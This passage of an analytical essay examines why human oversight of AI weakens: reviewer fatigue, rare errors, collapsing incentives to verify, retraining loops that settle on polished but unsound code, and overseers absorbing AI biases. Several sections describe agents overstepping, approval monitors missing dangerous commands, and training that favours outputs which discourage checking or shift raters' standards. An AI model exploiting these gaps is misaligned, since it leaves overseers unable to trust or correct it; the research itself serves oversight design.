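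More encouragingly, when participants saw the results for their own solutions after three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better aimed. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Ordinary use is also quite different, because a person who approves a silent defect may never find out.

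### Errors become rare

As a model improves, its mistakes become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and other cells. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of them, even though they had been told the proportion. When blasts were more common, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. So rarity made the students more inclined to answer "no", which is not the same as looking less carefully.

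Taking a majority vote among several reviewers can make this problem worse. Epping and colleagues found that at 10% prevalence, the majority of seven students missed more blasts than a single student did. This happens whenever each reviewer is more likely than not to miss the error. For example, if three reviewers each had a 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous command, as Anthropic's testers did, and judged independently, a majority would catch it only 5% of the time. If any one reviewer could block the command, they would stop it 35% of the time, but they would also raise more false alarms.

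Changing what reviewers get feedback on works better. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform that mixes in test images with known answers and tells workers whether they got them right. Blasts appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. When half of the test images showed blasts, instead of 20%, workers missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled images. The researchers also asked workers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and corrected them statistically. Image classifiers trained on the corrected labels detected blasts better, which indicates that this kind of labelling error carries over into the models.

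### Review volume grows

A faster agent produces more work, but its overseers have no more time to review it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said there was "no way" to go through all the permission requests. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. This fits older research, summarised in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and monitor automation less closely when they are busy.

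If a reviewer's attention is limited, asking for more approvals could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 agent actions, such as installing a package or deleting files. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed capacity. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

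Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions get past the guard, but it also tires the reviewer sooner. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through. When the guard sent everything, 57% got through. With a capacity of 50, 22% got through at the best setting and 39% when the guard sent everything.

Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data, and he says the result follows from that assumption. The percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for real reviewers. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands even early in the session, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect. Two-thirds of the actions in the simulation also counted as dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work.

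The argument only requires that one more routine request reduces overseers' attention enough that they miss more problems in later requests than they are likely to catch in that one. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that this loss could be substantial, but nobody can find the point where extra requests start to do more harm than good without measuring how people's attention declines as requests add up.

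### Checking does not pay

People may also check less because they gain too little from checking. Suppose a careful check takes a reviewer ten minutes and finds 80% of errors, and a missed error later takes up two hours of the reviewer's time. Checking then saves the reviewer time only if more than about 10% of the outputs contain errors. If the same missed error takes up 40 hours of the company's time, checking saves the company time whenever the error rate is above about 0.5%. Between those two rates, a sensible reviewer stops checking and the company loses time. These numbers are invented, but Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) proved in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that such a conflict can arise between an institution and fully rational workers.

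In their model, a worker decides whether to do a task or hand it to an AI, and how carefully to verify the AI's work. The decision to hand over tasks is all or nothing, so a slight difference in the ability to spot errors can lead one worker to keep doing the work by hand and another to hand it to the AI.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that paying reviewers for accuracy, to keep them checking carefully, becomes more expensive as the AI improves, because they are paid to check outputs that are almost always right. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by delaying adoption, relying on the AI alone, or even preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

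Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalised the result. A simple case shows how it works. The AI gives a wrong answer with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching a wrong answer, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2. The employer pays R for each answer that is correct in the end. The reviewer's expected gain is

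R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

At effort level e, extra effort earns the reviewer Rp per unit and adds e per unit to the burden of the work, so the reviewer stops at e = Rp. To keep effort at 0.8, the employer has to pay R = 0.8/p.

| AI error rate | Pay needed for effort of 0.8 | Effort if pay stays at 4 | Final error rate if pay stays at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.80 | 4.0% |
| 12.5% | 6.4 | 0.50 | 6.3% |
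| 5% | 16 | 0.20 | 4.0% |
| 1% | 80 | 0.04 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.004 | 0.1% |

Reviewing at an effort of 0.8 costs the reviewer the equivalent of only 0.32 in pay, but at an AI error rate of 0.1% the employer has to offer 800 to get that effort. If the employer keeps pay at 4, improving the AI from a 20% to a 12.5% error rate makes the final output worse, because the reviewer now misses 50% of the AI's errors instead of 20%. The approval gap in this example equals the effort e, since the reviewer accepts every correct answer and a share 1 − e of the wrong ones. With pay fixed at 4, the gap shrinks from 80 points when the AI is 80% accurate to 4 points when it is 99% accurate.

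Yin and colleagues proved that when pay is linear in accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. More elaborate schemes include bonuses for passing a threshold, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. If pay under these schemes depends only on whether answers are correct, the cost still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the lower bound they proved rises much more slowly. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, it goes up by half when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, compared with tenfold under linear pay.

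The result also depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative. In the simple case above, a fine of R for each missed error would create the same incentive as a bonus of R for each correct answer, and reviewers would rarely have to pay the fine, but few employers could impose one that large. The model also leaves out pride in one's work and fear of blame, which presumably keep some reviewers checking.

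Yin and colleagues propose a scheme in which the employer deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong AI answer on a small share ρ of tasks, called sentinel tasks. The employer pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects, instead of paying for overall accuracy. The reviewer's effort is then e = ρb, however accurate the AI is. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 16, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.8. The average bonus is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 per task, compared with about 80 under accuracy pay when the AI's error rate is 1%. The employer also has to pay for making the sentinel tasks.

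The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the sentinels, so Yin and colleagues suggest using mistakes the AI has actually made. They tested it on survey and protein data with simulated reviewers whose effort followed the model, so we don't yet know how well it works with real ones. The blood-cell experiments are somewhat encouraging, because workers missed fewer blasts when the test images with feedback contained more of them. Sentinels would also let a developer measure the approval gap directly, as Anthropic's planted command did. But they don't solve the problem for ordinary users, who review an agent's work without pay and may switch the prompts off.

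### When checking less is right

Checking less can also be the right response to a better model. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who can either put more effort into each project or take on more projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability accurately, the worker does best by spending less effort per project as the AI improves, and total output rises. If the worker overrates the AI, effort falls too far, and over some range a better AI lowers total output.

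People can also trust an AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true, with help from an AI's probability estimates. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but this made their own judgements only slightly less precise. A bigger problem was that they gave those judgements too much weight. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often by following it. The best policy was to automate these cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers estimate that with a frontier model from mid-2026, the best division of labour would be barely more accurate than full automation.

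Careful human review can still help. Anthropic's classifier did much better than the paid testers, but an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the company's agent had overstepped. The post called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

Overseers may approve more and check less because their trust is justified or because they have become complacent, so neither trend shows which is happening. Their confidence doesn't show it either, as the silent defects demonstrated. Trust is justified if the remaining scrutiny suits the model's actual error rate and the harm a mistake would do. In the example with the ten-minute check, suppose a new version of the model makes errors in 0.2% of its outputs, down from 5%. The check no longer benefits the reviewer or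 the company, so the reviewer is right to stop. If the error rate has only fallen to 2%, stopping still makes sense for the reviewer but is bad for the company.

To find out which case applies, a developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't rely on the reviewers' approvals. In the GitHub study, this could be how often approved changes later caused bugs, or a slow second review of early and late changes by people who don't know which are which. If the later changes were as faulty as the early ones, the rise in approvals would reflect complacency.

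An experiment could also separate justified trust from familiarity by changing the model without telling the reviewers. Reviewers whose trust is justified should check less after the model improves, check more after it gets worse, and stay more careful with the kinds of work where it still fails. If their checking declines in the same way whichever version they use, they are responding to familiarity. Anthropic's session data somewhat favour familiarity, because the agent presumably did not become safer between the first prompt and the fiftieth. Testers may have learned during the session that its requests were usually harmless, but that would hardly justify approving a clearly dangerous one.

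A reviewer may have good reason to trust a model and approve its work unread, but the developer then gets the same verdict on sound and unsound work. If a later round of retraining makes the model worse and the reviewer still approves everything, the developer will not see the decline in the feedback.

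## Can lax checking and a worse model keep each other in place?

In theory, lax checking and a worse model can keep each other in place. If overseers check little, polished but faulty work may win more approvals than sound work, so retraining makes the model produce more of it. If the faulty work rarely looks wrong, overseers have no reason to check more. It is unclear whether real retraining loops get stuck this way. Much depends on whether overseers ever learn of the faults they approved.

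### A loop with two stable points

The following example is a made-up illustration, and none of its numbers come from measurements. An AI assistant can write sound code, or code that is unsound but polished. When overseers check a piece of code, they approve it 90% of the time if it is sound and 10% of the time if it is unsound. When they don't check, they go by appearance and approve 80% of the sound code and 90% of the unsound code. If they check a share s of the code, their approval rates are

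sound code: 0.9s + 0.8(1 − s) = 0.8 + 0.1s

unsound code: 0.1s + 0.9(1 − s) = 0.9 − 0.8s.

The approval gap is therefore 0.9s − 0.1, which is zero when s is 1/9, or about 11%. Retraining favours sound code when scrutiny is above that level, and polished, unsound code when it is below.

Each round, the developer retrains the assistant to write whichever kind of code the overseers approve more often at their current rate of checking. If the overseers then reject more than 15% of the retrained assistant's code, they become wary and check 30% of its code in the next round. Otherwise they check 5%. The assistant always writes a little of the other kind too, so the overseers keep seeing both.

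| Round | Scrutiny | Sound code approved | Unsound code approved | Retrained assistant writes | Share of its code rejected | Scrutiny next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 83% | 66% | sound code | 17% | 30% |
| 2 (overloaded) | 5% | 80.5% | 86% | unsound code | 14% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 80.5% | 86% | unsound code | 14% | 5% |
| 4 (extra checks) | 20% | 82% | 74% | sound code | 18% | 30% |
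| 5 | 30% | 83% | 66% | sound code | 17% | 30% |

Without outside changes, the loop would repeat round 1 indefinitely. In round 2, a deadline leaves the overseers time to check only 5% of the code. Retraining switches the assistant to unsound code, and the overseers reject so little of it that they see no need to check more. The deadline passes, but round 3 would also repeat indefinitely without another change. In round 4, a manager asks the overseers to check 20% of the code for one round, and the loop returns to sound code and stays there.

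A developer who sees only approvals would prefer the unsound stable point, where overseers approve 86% of the code instead of 83%. The approval gap there is −5.5 points, so the feedback is misleading, and collecting more of it would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues rules out two stable points only if the data respond gradually and weakly enough to the model. Here, scrutiny jumps between 30% and 5%. Two theoretical arguments make such jumps plausible. Huang and colleagues found abrupt switches in delegation, which also occur between verifying an AI's output and accepting it unchecked, whatever the exact form of the costs. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that users keep their habits while most outputs satisfy them and change strategy once they see the model as unreliable.

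Both stable points exist only if the rejection rate that overseers tolerate is between 14% and 17%. If they became wary at 10%, the 14% they reject at the unsound point would alarm them, and the loop would always return to sound code. If they tolerated 18%, they would relax even when the code was sound, and the loop would always end at unsound code.

Slower retraining makes the loop harder to trap. Suppose each retraining changes only a quarter of the assistant's output, so three-quarters of the code is still sound after one overloaded round. Overseers who barely check reject 19.5% of sound code because it looks plain, so they reject about 18% of all code and become wary again. Trapping the loop then takes four overloaded rounds in a row, but one round above 11% scrutiny still frees it.

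With all-or-nothing retraining, even a very thorough check can fail. If the overseers checked everything in round 4, they would reject only 10% of the retrained assistant's sound code. They would then relax to checking 5%, and the next retraining would bring back the unsound code. A single round of extra checking can break this loop only if it covers less than 50%.

### Whether the faults come to light

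The unsound stable point exists because the overseers see only their own rejections and not later failures. But unsound code often breaks. Suppose the overseers add any failures they hear about to their rejections. At the unsound point, they reject 14 of every 100 pieces of code. If just two of the other 86 visibly fail, the total rises to 16%, and they start checking 30% again. The next retraining then restores sound code.

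Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey its applications, which include arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance. In the version that Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) used for an experiment in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. These are the points each of them earns:

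| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Employer inspects | employer 30, employee 20 | employer 10, employee 15 |
| Employer doesn't inspect | employer 45, employee 20 | employer 5, employee 35 |

If employees always shirked, employers would do better to inspect, because an inspection lets them withhold the wage. Employees would then do better to work, so employers would have no reason to inspect, and employees would do better to shirk again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so shirking and lax inspection cannot keep each other in place. At the game's only equilibrium, employers inspect at random 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. In the experiment, employers inspected 70% of the time and employees shirked about 46% of the time.

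Andreozzi (2002) showed that if two large populations play the game and gradually adapt, inspections and violations tend to rise and fall in cycles, so periods of bad behaviour eventually end.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to a pair of AI models, one that answers questions and one that audits the answers. The auditor receives a reward for each bad answer it catches and a penalty for each audit. Bad answers with no audits are an equilibrium only if the reward for a catch is no larger than the penalty for an audit. A large enough reward rules this out for an AI auditor, but a busy person could easily value a catch no more than the time an audit takes.

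The previous section's ten-minute check finds 80% of errors. Even when every output is wrong, the check saves the reviewer time only if a missed error would take up more than 12.5 minutes of their time.

An overseer may also not know that anything is wrong. In the experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues, employers could tell from their earnings whether the employee had shirked, even without inspecting. When the rules let them reward workers without an inspection, shirking fell to 15%. A reviewer who approves a security hole gets no such signal until somebody exploits it, perhaps years later. Reviewers' own confidence doesn't help much either, as the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed. Some participants even misread evidence from their own tests.

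Rejections are a poor warning sign because they depend on checking. In the worked example, an overseer who checks 30% of the unsound code rejects 34% of it. If the same overseer cuts back to checking 5%, the rejection rate falls to 14%. Someone who judges the assistant by its rejection rate would conclude that it had improved.

Even overseers who suspect a problem may leave the checking to others, since each person does all the work of their own checks while everyone shares the benefit of a better model. If 1,000 people each check 5% of their code and one of them starts checking everything, overall scrutiny rises to only 5.1%. It would take 65 such people to get above the 11% at which retraining favours sound code. Hila describes a broader version of the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which delegating without verification suits each user but lowers everyone's standards of knowledge when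 most people do it. Hila suggests that institutions set norms for verification, much as a manager did in round 4 of the example.

### Training on tired approvals

In the example, the assistant's code affects scrutiny only through the number of rejections. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose a more direct link. An alert overseer may study an agent's plan and withhold approval, while a tired one may accept any fluent rationale. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training can favour outputs that discourage careful checking, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers then check even less, and the next round of training reinforces the pattern. This can happen without the developer intending it, whenever approval is no longer a reliable sign of well-examined, correct work.

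This feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and argue for it from research on its separate steps. They cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and others in which users preferred models that flattered them. They don't report a test of the step that would close the loop, in which retraining on tired people's approvals makes a model's outputs harder to check. To look for the loop, they suggest tracking whether an agent's outputs become more confident or easier to skim as its overseers show signs of fatigue.

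In the worked example, suppose the polish on unsound code makes overseers check it half as often as sound code. Retraining then favours sound code only if they check more than 20% of it, instead of 11%. If they check the polished code a third as often, the threshold is 27%. In that case, at the usual 30% checking rate, the approval gap is 1 point instead of 17, so a little noise in the feedback could make retraining favour unsound code.

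Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseers lose the skills they need for checking. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. A loop could therefore become harder to leave the longer it stays at an unsound point. Suppose the overseers in the example lost so much skill that even a careful check passed 80% of the unsound code. Retraining would then favour sound code only if they carefully checked more than 50% of the code, so checking 30% would no longer be enough.

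Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, often while it is still working. They also argue that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable outputs even when these make them less sceptical. This is a reason to doubt that overseers will give low ratings to outputs that make checking difficult, but a developer could instruct paid raters to mark down a plan that leaves out its risky steps.

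A related loop can form even if the judges never tire. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies training in which the developer keeps retraining the reward model on the main model's latest answers. Training pushes the main model towards answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those answers can reinforce its errors. In the paper's simulations, the reward model learned from perfectly accurate judgements. In tests with small neural networks, this collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what made an answer good.

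The proposed remedy is a penalty that makes the main model's training account for its effect on the next reward model. It prevented the collapse in simulations and in a test with a small language model. But looking ahead helps because the judgements are accurate, so exploiting an error now lowers reward later. If the model can influence its overseers, looking ahead may instead create the incentive Carroll and colleagues described, to change the people who give the ratings.

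### When everyone wants the same thing

A retraining loop can get stuck even if nobody's interests conflict. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the AI and its users have the same incentives. Users adapt their behaviour strategically, and their prompts convey only part of what they want. The developer retrains "greedily", choosing what looks best on the existing data without trying alternatives to learn more about them.

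Banihashem and colleagues found that, in every version of the problem they consider, the system has a positive probability of exploring too little and settling at an outcome worse than the best one available. In some versions, which are not just rare borderline cases, the system ends up strictly worse than it began. Shared interests therefore don't guarantee a good outcome, though bad outcomes may still be uncommon, since a positive probability can be very small.

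For example, suppose an assistant is bad at drawing charts when it launches, so its users learn to ask for tables instead. The developer then gets plenty of feedback on tables and almost none on charts. Each retraining improves the tables, but the charts stay bad, although everyone would like better charts.

Exploration matters in the worked example too. The extra checks in round 4 work only because the assistant still writes some sound code. If it wrote only unsound code, overseers who checked everything would reject 90% of it, but retraining would have no approved sound code to build on. Language models usually vary their answers, which provides some exploration, but training can remove most of this variety when one kind of answer reliably scores better.

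Overseers can also leave, which can lower scrutiny even if nobody changes their habits. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies several platforms that learn from the same pool of people, each of whom uses the platform that serves them best. It finds cases in which the platforms almost surely end up with models that perform arbitrarily badly across the whole population, even though good models exist. In the worked example, suppose 20 of 100 users check everything and the rest check nothing, so overall scrutiny is 20%. If more than ten of the careful users get fed up and leave, scrutiny among those who remain falls below 11%, and retraining starts to favour unsound code.

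### Which stable point a loop reaches

If a retraining loop has several stable points, the one it reaches can depend on the starting model. A stable point's region of attraction is the set of starting models from which retraining leads to it. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2023) gives a simple example in which a model forecasts the probability of an event, and a higher forecast makes the event more likely. The event never happens if the forecast is 0 and always happens if it is 1, so both forecasts are stable and perfectly accurate.

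For forecasts between 0 and 1, with the curve that Dong and colleagues chose, the event's actual probability is below the forecast when the forecast is under about 0.227 and above it when the forecast is higher. If the developer starts at 0.30 and sets each new forecast to the latest observed frequency, the forecasts go 0.38, 0.54, 0.76, 0.94 and on towards 1. From 0.20 they go 0.17, 0.11, 0.02 and on towards 0. A small difference in the starting forecast therefore decides whether the event ends up always happening or never happening, and the forecasting error is zero in either case.

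Dong and colleagues also give general conditions for finding such regions. They compare ordinary retraining with an ideal process that lowers performative risk directly. Ordinary retraining ignores the model's influence on the data, and they treat that influence as a disturbance to the ideal process. If the disturbance is small enough, or doesn't push against the ideal process, retraining ends at or near the low point of performative risk whose region it started in. To apply these conditions, a developer would need to know how people respond to models it hasn't yet deployed. A low point of performative risk may also be a bad outcome, as the unsound point in the worked example shows.

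*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question when users' preferences change along with the model. A model generates outputs, users pick the ones they like, and the developer retrains the model on those picks, while the users' preferences move towards whatever the model produces. If the developer trains only on the picks, the loop can settle on any single kind of output, so that the model makes nothing else and the users' preferences match it. Wei and colleagues proved that a kind of output takes over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' preferences.

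In a test with an image generator and simulated users, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when the users initially preferred aeroplanes. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead.

Mixing in reference data that doesn't depend on the model or its users can remove this dependence on the starting point. Wei and colleagues proved that if the picks make up a small enough share of the training data, the loop has only one stable point and reaches it from any start. When ordinary images made up 90% of the data, all ten kinds of image kept roughly equal shares, whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. When ordinary images made up half the data and users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes didn't take over completely, but the four kinds of image that the researchers wanted to protect fell from 10% each to between 6% and 8%.

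The theorem gives developers little help in deciding how much reference data to use. At the experiment's settings, it guarantees a single stable point only if the users' picks make up less than one in ten billion training items. In practice, the loop was stable when they made up one in ten, so the true limit is much higher, but the theorem doesn't show what it is.

The simulated users' preferences also changed slowly, moving only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. After 20 rounds, more than four-fifths of the weight was still on what they had liked at the start. Aeroplanes therefore took over mostly because the users kept picking what they already liked, and we can learn little from the experiment about how far a model can change people's own standards.

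## Do overseers take over the model's standards?

Overseers can adopt an AI's errors, at least for a while. In laboratory experiments, people who had worked with a biased AI later made the same mistakes on their own. On a large public platform, voters became stricter about AI answers over 15 months, but at the end they still preferred much the same models. These findings are compatible because standards can change in several ways, some of which damage a retraining loop far more than others.

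### Strictness, values and adopted errors

An overseer's standard can change when the overseer becomes stricter or more lenient, values different qualities, or adopts the model's errors. Stricter overseers mark everything down but prefer the same outputs as before. Overseers whose values have shifted give more weight to some qualities, such as fluency, and less to others. Overseers who have adopted a model's errors judge most outputs as before but no longer recognise the mistakes that the model tends to make.

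In this example with invented scores, overseers initially weight correctness at 0.7 and fluency at 0.3. The plain answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.3 for fluency, the polished answer scores 0.5 and 0.8, and the flawed answer scores 0.4 and 0.5. The flawed answer contains a mistake that the model often makes, and overseers who have adopted that mistake rate the answer 0.9 for correctness instead of 0.4.

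| Answer | At first | Everything marked down by 0.1 | Equal weights | Error adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Polished | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Flawed | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Greater strictness doesn't change the ranking of the answers. The new weights rank the polished answer first. Adopting the error moves the flawed answer from last place to first without changing the other two scores, so a developer who checked only ordinary answers would not notice the change.

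Hardt's formula for the stable point gives the same result over many rounds. If overseers mark every output down by a constant c, the stable scores become (αf* − c)/(1 − β). With α = 0.2, β = 0.7 and c = 0.1, every score ends up 0.33 lower and the order stays the same. A shift in values changes f* itself, so retraining converges to the new ranking. Errors that overseers adopt from the model raise the scores of only some outputs, so they can reverse the order, as in the earlier case where the model's influence varied between items.

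Stricter scoring can still erase a ranking if overseers only approve or reject answers. Suppose they approve anything that scores above 0.6. At first they approve only the plain answer. Once they mark everything down by 0.1, they reject all three, and their feedback no longer distinguishes between the answers.

### Learning a bias from an AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tests whether people learn an AI's bias, starting with a task in which people are already slightly biased. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and the network classified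 65% of new sets as more sad.

Fifty new participants first did the task alone and showed no overall bias. Then, for each of 300 sets, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their minds. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer 33% of the time. In a separate test without a partner, people changed only 4% of their answers.

Participants may change an answer out of simple deference, but their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's verdict on the same faces, also drifted. They called 51% of the sets more sad in the first block of trials with the network and 61% in the last.

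Human partners had much less effect. When the answers came from other people, participants changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, and their first answers didn't drift. One reason is that the human partners were less biased than the network. Another is that participants changed their minds more often when they thought the answers came from an AI. When the researchers passed off the network's answers as a person's, participants changed their minds in 17% of disagreements. When the researchers passed off a person's answers as an AI's, participants did so in 32%, almost as often as with the real network. First answers drifted under both false labels, but less than when participants knew they were working with the network.

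The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on two artificial sets of labels, each with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the network's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were otherwise random, it called every set of faces more sad, because the best guess is always the more common answer if the labels are unrelated to the faces.

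If overseers hardly check the outputs they approve, their feedback is mostly noise plus whatever slight preference they share. A model retrained to maximise approval can learn only that preference, so a small bias in the feedback could become a large one in the model.

In another experiment, 120 participants estimated the percentage of dots in a cloud that were moving right, giving each estimate before seeing an AI's. After working with an accurate AI, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After working with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by about 2 points, a small part of its bias. Participants thought the accurate AI had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large. Asking overseers whether a model has changed their judgement may therefore reveal little.

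Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain their network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so the experiment covers only part of a retraining loop. They also didn't test whether the bias lasted beyond the session.

### Errors that remain when the AI is gone

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports experiments in which people worked first with an AI and then without it. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of tissue using a simple rule, for example that an image was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. The simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 images and wrong on all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

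In the second experiment, with 199 participants, people with the AI got 35% of these ten images wrong, against 6% for people without it. Everyone then classified 25 more images alone. Those who had used the AI still got 18% of the 40/60 images wrong, against 5% for the others. Both groups made almost no errors on the other image types that had a right answer. In the third experiment, the error rate on the 40/60 images fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was gone. About 81% of the participants in that experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

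Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, replicated the effect with 243 new participants. In the final phase, without AI, people who had used the AI got 24% of the affected images wrong, compared with 6% for a control group that never had its help. A third group read a warning before using the AI that such systems can be biased and make mistakes. This group got 15% wrong, but the difference from the unwarned group was not significant, so it is unclear how much the warning helped. Both groups that used the AI had made more errors while using it (32% with the warning and 35% without), so some of the influence faded quickly.

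Other evidence suggests the effect isn't limited to made-up diseases. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Vicente and others in which medical trainees repeated an AI's bias when they later made decisions without it. The trainees were also slightly more accurate on cases the AI had got right, so they took over some of its skill too.

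The same review covers an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which a personalised conversation with an AI corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. The benefit was still measurable two months later. The conversation was meant to change people's minds, unlike most work with an assistant.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a 2026 paper, describes hiring experiments in which participants copied a moderately biased model's racial preferences almost exactly but pushed back when the bias was extreme. This suggests that overseers are more likely to adopt errors that look reasonable.

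In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 782 participants chose character traits for strangers based on their photographs. AI suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped than before, and suggestions that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias. Because the suggestions were on the screen while participants chose, the experiments show that people follow an AI's advice but don't establish that they learn from it.

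If overseers adopt a model's errors and keep them after a developer replaces the model, this creates a problem for Hardt's argument that the independent signal pulls a model back towards what people would have said anyway. Those errors no longer depend on the deployed model, so they become part of the independent signal, and retraining would teach them to the new model.

### Would people also rank things wrongly?

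Neither the experiments with faces nor those with tissue images show that people lost the ability to tell cases apart. If participants in the tissue experiments had started calling an image positive when at least 40% of its cells were dark, instead of more than half, they would have gotten the 40/60 images wrong but still gotten the 30/70 images right. They would also have called evenly split images positive, as people who had used the AI tended to do. They could still have correctly identified the darker of two images.

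The drift towards "more sad" also fits a moved cut-off. If people adopted the AI's cut-off, only their strictness changed, and a developer who asked for comparisons might never have seen an error. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues raise a similar problem with another diagnostic study, in which accuracy alone could not show whether discrimination had improved or the cut-off had moved.

One of Glickman and Sharot's experiments did ask participants to compare options. They saw photographs of six people of different races and genders and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32% of the time at first, and 38% of the time after seeing pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly. Exposure to a model's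 outputs can therefore change which option people prefer, as well as how readily they say yes.

### Stricter voters who keep their preferences

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for the better one, a tie, or both being bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It includes only pairs of models with fixed versions, so model updates could not have caused changes in the votes.

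For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% over the period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, because it was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts with a single question. The same voters, whom the study tracked by network address, became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote.

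Voters' preferences between models changed much less. From January to August 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (95% confidence interval −1.9 to +1.9 points). That share did fall earlier, by up to 9 points in the months after May 2023, when there were few votes and few models.

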